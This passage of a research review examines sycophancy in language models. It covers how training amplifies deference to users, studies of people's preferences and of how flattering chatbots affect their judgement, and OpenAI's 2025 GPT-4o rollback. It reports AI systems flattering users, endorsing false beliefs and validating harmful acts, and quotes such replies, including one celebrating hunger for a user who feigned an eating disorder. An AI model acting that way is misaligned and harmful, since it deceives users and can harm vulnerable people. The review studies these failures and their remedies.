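where *p*ₒ is the probability of the model's own answer and *p*ₛ that of the suggested answer. The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this gap. A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the model's top choice, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 70 per cent and the user's suggested answer 10 per cent. The gap in log probability is ln 7, or 1.95. On another question the figures are 45 and 30 per cent, and the gap is 0.41. If the user's suggestion shifts both gaps by 1 in its favour, the model's own answer stays ahead by 0.95 on the first question but falls behind by 0.59 on the second. The user had the same influence both times, yet a count of changed answers would record a change only on the second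 question.

Yao and colleagues applied this to 13 checkpoints (saved copies) from five lines of open models. Each model has 7 or 8 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. Some checkpoints were base models, which had only been pretrained. Some had also learned from example conversations, and others had gone through preference training or were the finished product.

Post-training made the margin by which a model's answer typically led the alternatives two to twenty times larger, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets. A post-trained model can therefore change its answer less often than its base model even though the user's suggestion influences it just as strongly. The larger margin also makes the model harder to correct when it is wrong.

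### What appears at each stage of training

Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. The base models also deferred more to more credible speakers, such as a professor rather than a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons between speakers for each finished model on each set of questions. In 196 of the 200 comparisons, the same speaker had more influence on both the finished model and its base model.

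Much of this influence had little to do with trust. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't indicate which answer is correct, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B. Mentioning a letter apparently makes a model more likely to produce it.

The pattern was different when models were challenged in conversation. After the objection "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, even when both had been equally confident. The finished models abandoned more than half of their least confident correct answers and between 6 and 52 per cent of their most confident ones.

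Naming an alternative answer had a stronger effect. When the user included "I think the answer is X" in the original question, post-trained models switched answers on 12 to 52 per cent of the questions they had got right. When the user said it after the model had answered, they switched on 61 to 100 per cent. The post-trained OLMo-2 models abandoned all of their firmest answers. The finished Qwen2.5 model kept about three quarters of its firmest answers, so post-training doesn't have to produce this behaviour.

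The evidence that post-training causes models to give way comes from only three base models, because the fourth stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. The evidence is also weaker for cases where the user names an alternative answer, because Llama 3.1's base model then switched its answer about half the time.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that base models gave way even more often. They tested three families of small open models with longer, free-form answers. The base models abandoned correct answers in 59 to 78 per cent of cases, and the rates were lower after training on example conversations. The apparent conflict with Yao and colleagues may come from the objections, since Yang and colleagues used increasingly elaborate rebuttals, the last of which cited a source. The base version of Llama 3.1 gave way in 59 per cent of cases, close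 to the half that Yao and colleagues found when the user named an alternative. Base models therefore seem to resist objections unless they are specific.

Social sycophancy rose sharply after models were trained on example conversations. On ELEPHANT, scores were 41 to 53 per cent for the base models, 75 to 84 per cent after this training and 74 to 88 per cent after preference training. Across three benchmarks and three lines of models, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

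OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in the final stage of training, in which a program checks whether answers are correct. Training on checkable problems can therefore change a model's behaviour on questions that have no correct answer.

### Do people's preferences reward flattery?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that training on people's preferences rewards agreement. Sharma and colleagues reported evidence for this in 2023, finding that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

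Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training could magnify such a preference. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

*p* × *e*^(*βr*)

where *p* is the probability before this training, *r* is the reward that a second model predicts from people's choices, and *β* is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 30 per cent of the time, and every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correction. With *β* at 1, it will agree 54 per cent of the time after training, and with *β* at 2, 76 per cent. If corrections earn the extra point instead, agreement falls to 14 per cent with *β* at 1.

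The starting rate of agreement also matters. With *β* at 1, a model that agreed only 1 per cent of the time would rise to less than 3 per cent. In this account, preference training amplifies existing sycophancy, which fits the finding that base models defer to claims.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia used public reward models to score answers to questions in which the user held a mistaken belief. On 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. Corrections scored higher on most of the questions, so rewards based on preferences often favour the truth. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on the questions where endorsements scored higher and decreased on the others. OpenAI also partly blamed user feedback for the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update that it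 withdrew in 2025.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues directly examined people's choices in three large datasets. The choices came from paid workers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, visitors to the leaderboard site in Chatbot Arena, and people in five countries in Community Alignment.

| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
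| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these gaps weak and say they are often largest where agreement is appropriate. People leaned towards the more agreeable answer, choosing it about 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in the third, excluding ties.

Their breakdown by type of claim is less reassuring than the averages. In Chatbot Arena, whose data come from real users, the gap was 14.2 per cent for valid factual claims but 23.4 per cent for invalid claims about morals or relationships, the largest gap they list. In Community Alignment, the gap for these invalid claims was −2.3 per cent, so the preference depends heavily on whom the developer asks and how.

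They also didn't train a model on these choices, so they can't say how much sycophancy the gaps would produce. By the formula above, strong training could turn a modest preference into a large change. Meta also trains chatbots on people's preferences, so it has an interest in the answer, although the team has published its code.

The experiments support a narrower version of the usual explanation. Some preference data rewards agreement, and training on it can amplify sycophancy, but most of the sycophancy in the open models studied was there before preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may deserve more of the blame than users' tastes. That conclusion is less secure for commercial chatbots, whose developers don't publish their checkpoints. Many of the example conversations used to train the open models also came from larger chatbots that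 had already gone through preference training, so those conversations may indirectly reflect people's preferences.

### Graders' instructions and users' profiles

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to grade answers during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness. They didn't mention sycophancy in their request, but the instructions Claude wrote for social harmony were to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

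The team then trained some copies of a small Llama model with these instructions and others with instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88 per cent in the first group and 36.93 per cent in the second, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. A copy trained with neutral instructions scored 37.89 per cent, so emphasising the values added only about two points.

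The gap was still growing when training stopped, but the team had chosen the values because they were likely to cause the problem. Of twenty values picked at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant instructions can teach a model to agree too readily, but not how often this happens at AI companies.

Personalisation had a larger effect. Many assistants store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from five companies by putting a one-paragraph profile of the invented user directly before the message. Inappropriate agreement rose for every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini.

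A profile of a different person had little effect, so the extra text alone wasn't the cause. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement. When that conversation came between the profile and the message, agreement rose by only 2.42 points in total. Earlier conversation that revealed a personality raised agreement by about two points, even when it was someone else's.

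The researchers wrote each message to suit the person in the matching profile. Real profiles may be incomplete, out of date or irrelevant to the question, and would then probably have less effect. The models also gave only one reply to each message, so the test can't show whether the effect grows over months of use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a task calls for factual correction. This wouldn't require retraining the assistant.

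### Training for warmth

Companies also train chatbots to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this affects what the chatbots say. They retrained five language models to sound warmer and compared each with its original version (University of Oxford, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, 2026).

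The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks, and the problem was worse when users expressed vulnerability. The study's earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), also found that warmth raised errors more when the question included the user's belief. The Oxford Internet Institute's project page (2026) gives the example of a hoax that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models reject it, but a warm one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

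In a public statement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describe the warm chatbots as up to 30 per cent less accurate and 40 per cent more likely to validate false beliefs. The first figure seems to be a drop in percentage points misreported as a percentage. If a model's accuracy falls from 90 to 60 per cent, it drops by 30 percentage points, which makes the model 33 per cent less accurate. The second figure is a relative increase, so a rise from 20 to 28 per cent would be a 40 per cent increase.

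Each pair of chatbots started from the same model, so the retraining must have caused the difference. The result is good evidence that developers should retest a chatbot's accuracy after changing its tone. Friendly chatbots aren't necessarily less accurate, because a developer can train for warmth and accuracy together, using examples of kind replies that still correct the user.

### Sycophancy as a response to evidence

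Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models treat any claim they read as evidence, and that factual sycophancy occurs when they give an unsupported claim too much weight. A model that gives way to a user may therefore not be seeking approval.

Some response to a user's claim is rational. Suppose a source picks one of four options, is right a share *a* of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three. If its mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the push that its claim deserves is

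ln(3*a* / (1 − *a*))

This is 3.3 for a source that is right 90 per cent of the time, 0.7 for one that is right 40 per cent of the time, and zero for one that guesses at random. A model that never responded to users would ignore useful information.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Each question came with a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from a credible source than from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt said it had a better track record. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually switched to the source's.

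The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. This is good evidence against the idea that these models agree in order to please whoever is reading. It is weaker evidence about where the behaviour comes from, because training that rewarded agreement could have instilled a habit that persists even when the user won't see the answer. The researchers also told the models in the prompts that only factual correctness would count, which may have suppressed any attempt to please.

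The evidence view doesn't explain everything. A claim from the user had more effect than the same claim from a neutral third party. In the smaller models that Yao and colleagues tested, merely mentioning an option shifted the models' answers, although a mention is not evidence.

Some test results are hard to interpret as evidence of sycophancy. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models probability exercises with misleading suggestions. When the suggestion included a wrong solution written by another model, performance fell by 34 per cent on average, compared with 11 and 7 per cent for two other types of suggestion. Some of the larger fall may reflect deference to the user, but a plausible wrong argument can also mislead a solver who isn't deferring to anyone.

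### Remedies that also block corrections

If deference and learning from evidence are closely linked, reducing deference may also make models worse at learning from evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested this by suggesting wrong answers to questions that models had originally got right, and correct answers to questions they had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 appears much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Sonnet 5. But it was also much less responsive to a source described as trustworthy, adopting that source's suggestion 27 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. Instructions to resist the user's opinion also made models less responsive to trustworthy sources.

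The team found a similar link inside two small open models. In each model, it identified 1,000 numbers, out of billions, that supported deference to users and set them to zero. Deference fell and general abilities barely changed, but the models also accepted fewer correct answers from experts and reference works. The team found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism caused excessive praise or social sycophancy, so a remedy for agreement with false claims may not stop a chatbot from flattering people.

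*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports the same trade-off for several remedies, some applied during training and some afterwards. Reducing sycophancy often reduced rational updating too, even when the researchers tried to improve both at once. Adjusting the models' internal signals to separate the two behaviours brought modest gains that varied by model.

Telling a model not to be sycophantic is the easiest remedy, but it can backfire. When Bhalla and Gligorić added "Do not be sycophantic" to debate questions, Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 became more likely to contradict the user. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that a similar instruction cut the rate of errors that matched the user's false belief by up to 6.5 percentage points, but sometimes also turned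 correct answers into expressions of uncertainty.

A more specific instruction worked better. Bhalla and Gligorić showed the models ten examples of a five-step method:

1. Identify what the user is suggesting.
2. Consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite.
3. Work out an answer from general knowledge.
4. State the answer while ignoring the user's suggestion.
5. Weigh both possibilities and give a final answer.

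This brought most scores on the debate questions close to zero, including Llama's. The models hadn't simply started giving the same answer to everything, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model checked for this, still responded to real evidence. But Haiku, which already tended to contradict users, did so more. The extra steps also make every answer longer and more expensive.

Developers could change the training reward instead. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose subtracting a penalty when an answer endorses a false belief, just large enough to stop preference training from increasing sycophancy. In the earlier example, a penalty of one point would cancel the extra reward and keep agreement at 30 per cent. It would not lower agreement further, so it can't remove sycophancy that a model learned earlier. Developers also need a reliable way to tell which users are mistaken and which answers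 endorse the mistake. The researchers proved that their penalty changes the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible, by a standard mathematical measure, but they have not trained a model with it.

Jiang and colleagues tried to detect sycophancy after a model has replied, so that software could warn the user. Their best detector, which uses only the model's reply, had an average AUROC of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. It reached 0.88 on replies from Mistral's models but only 0.60 on those from Google's Gemini, and detectors did worse on models absent from their training data.

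## Experiments on people who use agreeable chatbots

To measure whether chatbots' flattery affects people, researchers randomly assign participants to chatbots that differ in how readily they agree, then compare what the participants think and do. Testing the models alone can't show this effect, because someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel may see through its praise or may have already decided what to do.

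The best-known study of this kind is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). It compares advice from 11 models with advice from people, then reports three experiments with 2,405 participants.

### How often models took the user's side

The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open-weight models. Cheng and colleagues gave them three sets of prompts:

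- 3,027 requests for advice, each with a reply from a Reddit user or a professional advice columnist.
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other readers had decided that all of these authors were.
- 6,560 statements describing something potentially harmful that the user had done or might do.

The measure was the endorsement rate,

*A* / (*A* + *N*)

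where *A* is the number of replies that explicitly endorse the user's action and *N* the number that explicitly do not.

The models endorsed the user's action far more often than the human advisers, who did so 39 per cent of the time. In 51 per cent of the forum posts, the models judged that the poster was not at fault. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. Readers replied that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable". The models also endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful statements, which included a plan to forge a supervisor's signature.

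### Is it 49 per cent or 49 percentage points?

According to the paper's abstract, AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* treated this figure as a relative increase, reporting that a model is "49 percent more likely" to affirm the user. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), argues that the figure is a difference in percentage points.

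The results section gives the difference for the advice requests as 48, so the two readings are:

- Relative increase: 39 × 1.48 = 58 per cent
- Percentage points: 39 + 48 = 87 per cent

The paper's chart shows that the second is right. It labels each model with its difference from the human rate of 39 per cent. As The Decoder notes, these differences run from 38 points for Mistral-7B to 55 for one of Meta's Llama models. The models therefore endorsed users' actions between 77 and 94 per cent of the time, so their average can't be 58. In relative terms, they did so about 123 per cent more often than people did (87 / 39 = 2.23), so the press reports that used a relative 49 per cent understated the gap.

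However, the 87 per cent endorsement rate leaves out replies that took no clear side. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies counted. The study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), also calculates explicit endorsements as a share of all replies. By that measure, nine of the eleven models still endorsed users more often than people did, but Mistral-7B and a Qwen model did so less often.

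The other two figures are harder to interpret. A model that judged the forum posts at random would clear half the posters, so the 51 per cent could reflect poor judgement as well as flattery. The 47 per cent has no human comparison. It also provides little evidence about crime, since only about 5 per cent of the statements involved something illegal. The most common categories were harm to relationships, irresponsibility and rudeness.

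Online advice may also be a harsh baseline. Reddit users often vote for blunt answers, and a friend would probably be kinder. Cheng and colleagues got similar results on the forum posts when paid online workers judged them, but these workers were strangers too. The comparison shows that models are more approving than strangers and columnists, but it can't show how approving models should be, because nobody knows how often the people asking for advice deserved support.

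### Three experiments on quarrels

Cheng and colleagues preregistered their experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. In the first two, each participant imagined having written one of four forum posts about everyday disputes, such as those over household chores or family. Readers had judged all four writers to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had cleared them. The participants, who didn't know the readers' verdict, read a reply telling them they were either in the right or in the wrong.

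The first experiment also varied the tone, so that some replies sounded like a close friend and others like a machine. In the second experiment, AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed that a person had written theirs.

In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers gave the sycophantic version hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other version instructions to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". When given the same conversations without these instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users at rates similar to the sycophantic version's, so that version was not exaggerated.

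Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how the groups that received sycophantic responses differed from the others.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
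| Feeling in the right | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.53 (43% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 (28% lower) | −1.03 (21% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects were smallest when the conflict was real. This makes sense because people already know much more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, so one conversation adds less.

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live conversations, they trusted the sycophantic version 8 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

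Giving replies a machine-like tone, one possible remedy, did not change their effects on people's judgement. Participants who knew that a reply came from AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much, so labelling advice as AI-generated would probably not protect people from flattery. Replies had more influence on participants who saw their adviser as objective.

The sycophantic version may have worked partly because it rarely asked users to consider the other person's point of view. Fewer than 10 per cent of its messages did this, and the critical version did it much more often.

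All of these are ratings or stated intentions, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised to anyone. The closest measure to behaviour was the letters participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75 per cent of those who read critical replies apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50 per cent of those who read sycophantic ones. This analysis was exploratory, and apologising in a letter written for a survey has no consequences for the participant.

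### The missing neutral group

The main weakness of these experiments is that every participant received either approval or disapproval. If approval had left people's views unchanged and criticism had made them feel a point less justified, the results would have looked the same. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. That concern is reasonable, but a group that talked to no chatbot would have avoided the problem.

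For the experiment on real conflicts, the researchers deliberately chose situations in which either side could have a good case. Some participants were presumably in the right, but the critical chatbot told all of them that they had behaved badly. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can change people's view of a quarrel, but it can't show that the flattered participants judged their quarrels less accurately. The first two experiments support that claim better, because other readers had agreed that the author was in the wrong.

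*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added the neutral comparison. Two of its researchers also worked on the *Science* paper. One model drafted each of the neutral chatbot's replies, and another removed any approving language. In one experiment, 1,099 people talked to either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot about a conflict with another person. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one, and they were just as able to see that person's side.

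This null result suggests that much of the effect in the *Science* paper may have come from the criticism. The experiment is not a direct replication, because blaming someone else is different from believing that one is in the right.

### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer trial with 1,364 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks.

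By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than for people with the neutral chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This difference of 0.20 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the neutral group to about its 42nd percentile.

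The researchers suggest that people compare how well the chatbot and their friends understand them. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41 per cent of the fall in satisfaction. But the researchers could not control the size of the gap directly, so other explanations are possible.

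Many other measures did not differ between the sycophantic and neutral groups:

- how much time participants spent with other people
- how well they felt other people understood them
- how certain they were of their views after each session
- how willing they were to admit that they might be wrong
- whether they rated themselves above the average person.

The last result differs from what Rathje and colleagues found in earlier experiments, in which people discussed political issues such as gun control with a chatbot and a control group chatted about cats and dogs (PsyPost, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*). Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's political views more extreme and improved their opinion of themselves. Either that boost to self-image fades, or it depends on the topic.

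The three-week trial is the best evidence so far about repeated use, but three weeks is short compared with years of confiding in a chatbot. The fall in satisfaction was one of many outcomes the researchers measured, and they had registered it as exploratory, so another team should test it before anyone treats it as established.

### How a careful reasoner can be misled

Flattery might mislead people by appealing to their vanity, but Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that vanity isn't necessary. They consider a perfectly logical user who updates beliefs with Bayes' rule. After seeing evidence *d*, the probability of a hypothesis *h* is proportional to

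*p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*)

where *p*(*h*) is its probability beforehand and *p*(*d* | *h*) is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

The user tells a chatbot their best guess and asks for more evidence. An unbiased chatbot ignores the guess and picks examples from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one picks examples that would be typical if the guess were correct. The user doesn't know the sycophantic chatbot is doing this and treats its examples as new evidence.

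Suppose someone has to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, and has seen 2-4-6. The true rule allows any three even numbers, which in this simplified game gives 100 possible sets. The user gives a 60 per cent probability to a narrower rule, "even numbers that go up by two", which allows only 10 of those sets, and 40 per cent to the true rule. The sycophantic chatbot offers 8-10-12. That set had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the true one, so the user's confidence in the narrow rule rises to

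(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.01) = 94 per cent

A second example of this kind would raise it above 99 per cent. An unbiased chatbot would choose from all 100 sets, and its example would disprove the narrow rule nine times out of ten.

Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such users, belief in each hypothesis is the same after the sycophantic chatbot's evidence as before it. In the example, 60 per cent of users guess the narrow rule and end up 94 per cent sure of it. Of the 40 per cent who guess the true rule, one in ten sees a set that also fits the narrow rule and becomes 94 per cent sure of the narrow rule, while the rest reject the narrow rule. The average belief in the narrow rule is therefore 0.64 × 0.94, which is still 60 per cent, even though most users have become more confident.

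### The number game

Batista and Griffiths tested this prediction on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The rule was again "all three numbers must be even". In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third sets.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
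|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Freely, with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With no special instructions, the chatbot had about the same effect as when it was told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often. Most of them still failed, but they became much less sure of their wrong answers.

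The confidence results fit the theory well, but the discovery results are less clear because the difference between confirming and contradicting people's guesses could be due to chance. In the random group, 16 per cent of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent in the confirming group, but these dropouts are too few to explain a fivefold difference.

The ordinary chatbot may have produced sets resembling the earlier ones simply because it was continuing a number game, rather than to please the user. Batista and Griffiths list this among the possible causes. They also tested a version instructed to praise the user enthusiastically, and 11.8 per cent of its users found the rule. That is no worse than with the ordinary chatbot, which suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the compliments.

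### When people expect the flattery

The proof assumes that users don't know the chatbot is selecting evidence to suit them. A user who expects a slant can allow for it, just as readers of a job reference allow for its enthusiasm. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found signs that people do this.

Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions, drawn from 30 kinds that economists and other social scientists often study. These included how to divide savings between investments, how much money to give a stranger and where the stock market would go. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, some discussed it with a more sycophantic one and some didn't use a chatbot.

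The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet the gap between participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations smaller than among people who used no chatbot. It would have grown if people had simply absorbed the chatbot's arguments. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, but did not widen it.

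Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Concern about sycophancy apparently led many of them to overlook that a flattering chatbot may still pass on useful facts. On tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. The gap between people narrowed more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments. It also narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly, who may have learned to discount its praise.

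A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. A young investor and a retired one should probably take different risks, and advice that made their choices more alike could harm both. Dividing money in an experiment is less personal than a quarrel with a partner, so people may need approval less.

Conlon and Schwardmann therefore show that the *Science* paper's results don't extend to decisions in general, but they don't refute those results. They also note that Rathje and colleagues found effects from deliberately sycophantic chatbots but found no effects from standard models on political attitudes.

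### Do people prefer flattery?

If users prefer flattery, companies have a reason to supply it, both to keep customers and because developers train models on people's preferences. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose AI that agrees with them"; Lee, 2026) reports that Hall and Hart (2026) tested this preference with 438 people in a study published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Each participant chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's thoughts, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour.

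People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who used the challenging chatbot wrote longer messages, explained their thinking in more depth and felt they had learned more. The default chatbot was close to the validating one on attraction, enjoyment and engagement.

Hall and Hart treat the longer, more detailed messages as a sign of mental effort. That is plausible, but people may also write more because a chatbot that disagrees with them gives them more to argue about. Trials of AI tutors have shown that feeling you have learned something is weak evidence that you have. The similarity between the default and validating chatbots is more informative, because most people use the default.

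In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 participants had short conversations with three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, without knowing which was which. They then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

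In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, although that difference was of borderline statistical significance. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, so these results don't contradict the other studies. People seem to like some validation but dislike too much.

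If so, a company that follows its users' preferences would keep its chatbot well short of constant praise, but the chatbot might still agree with users more than is good for them. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

### When validation helps

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions about ChatGPT and found that some users described its validation as therapeutic. About 9 per cent of the discussions raised serious concerns, for example that constant approval can encourage people to cut off friends or make bad decisions. People who post about a chatbot's flattery aren't typical users, so the study can't show how many people the flattery helps or harms.

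In TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits*, a specialist in technology and mental health says that validation can help people accept their experiences and acknowledge their pain, but becomes dangerous when it encourages harmful behaviour. For example, a chatbot can tell a user that their anger is understandable without agreeing that they should send an angry message.

People in the experiments did get some of this benefit. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked 391 people to discuss a personal situation, those who used the sycophantic chatbot reported more emotional support and more recognition of their strengths than those who used the neutral one. In the three-week trial, people also felt better straight after talking to the sycophantic chatbot. But by the end, their general emotional well-being was no better than that of people who used the neutral or challenging chatbot.

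The design of that trial made validation look less useful than it may be. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done, or was considering, something questionable, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Cheng and colleagues also limited their topics, avoiding serious conflicts to protect participants, so their experiments leave out people who blame themselves for a partner's abuse. Telling such a person "you did nothing wrong" may be both comforting and true, and a chatbot trained to challenge every user could harm them.

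## Company logs and post-mortems on sycophancy in use

Experiments can show how flattery affects people, but measuring how often chatbots flatter their users in everyday life requires records of ordinary conversations, which only the companies hold. After a failed update, OpenAI described part of what it knew, and Anthropic later published a study of its own users.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version agreed with users and praised them far too readily. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

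OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found this explanation "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which he compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

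In the second account, OpenAI says it had adjusted how the model used feedback and memory and had given it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores replies on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. This time it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

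A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback carries more than a third of the total weight, the flattering reply gets the higher combined score, so training favours it even though the main reward is still higher for the frank one.

OpenAI's explanation fits the evidence that people's preferences can reward agreement, but the company called it an early assessment. Neither account describes a test that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up data.

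### Why OpenAI released it

Before release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, and on its general behaviour, with good results. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it.

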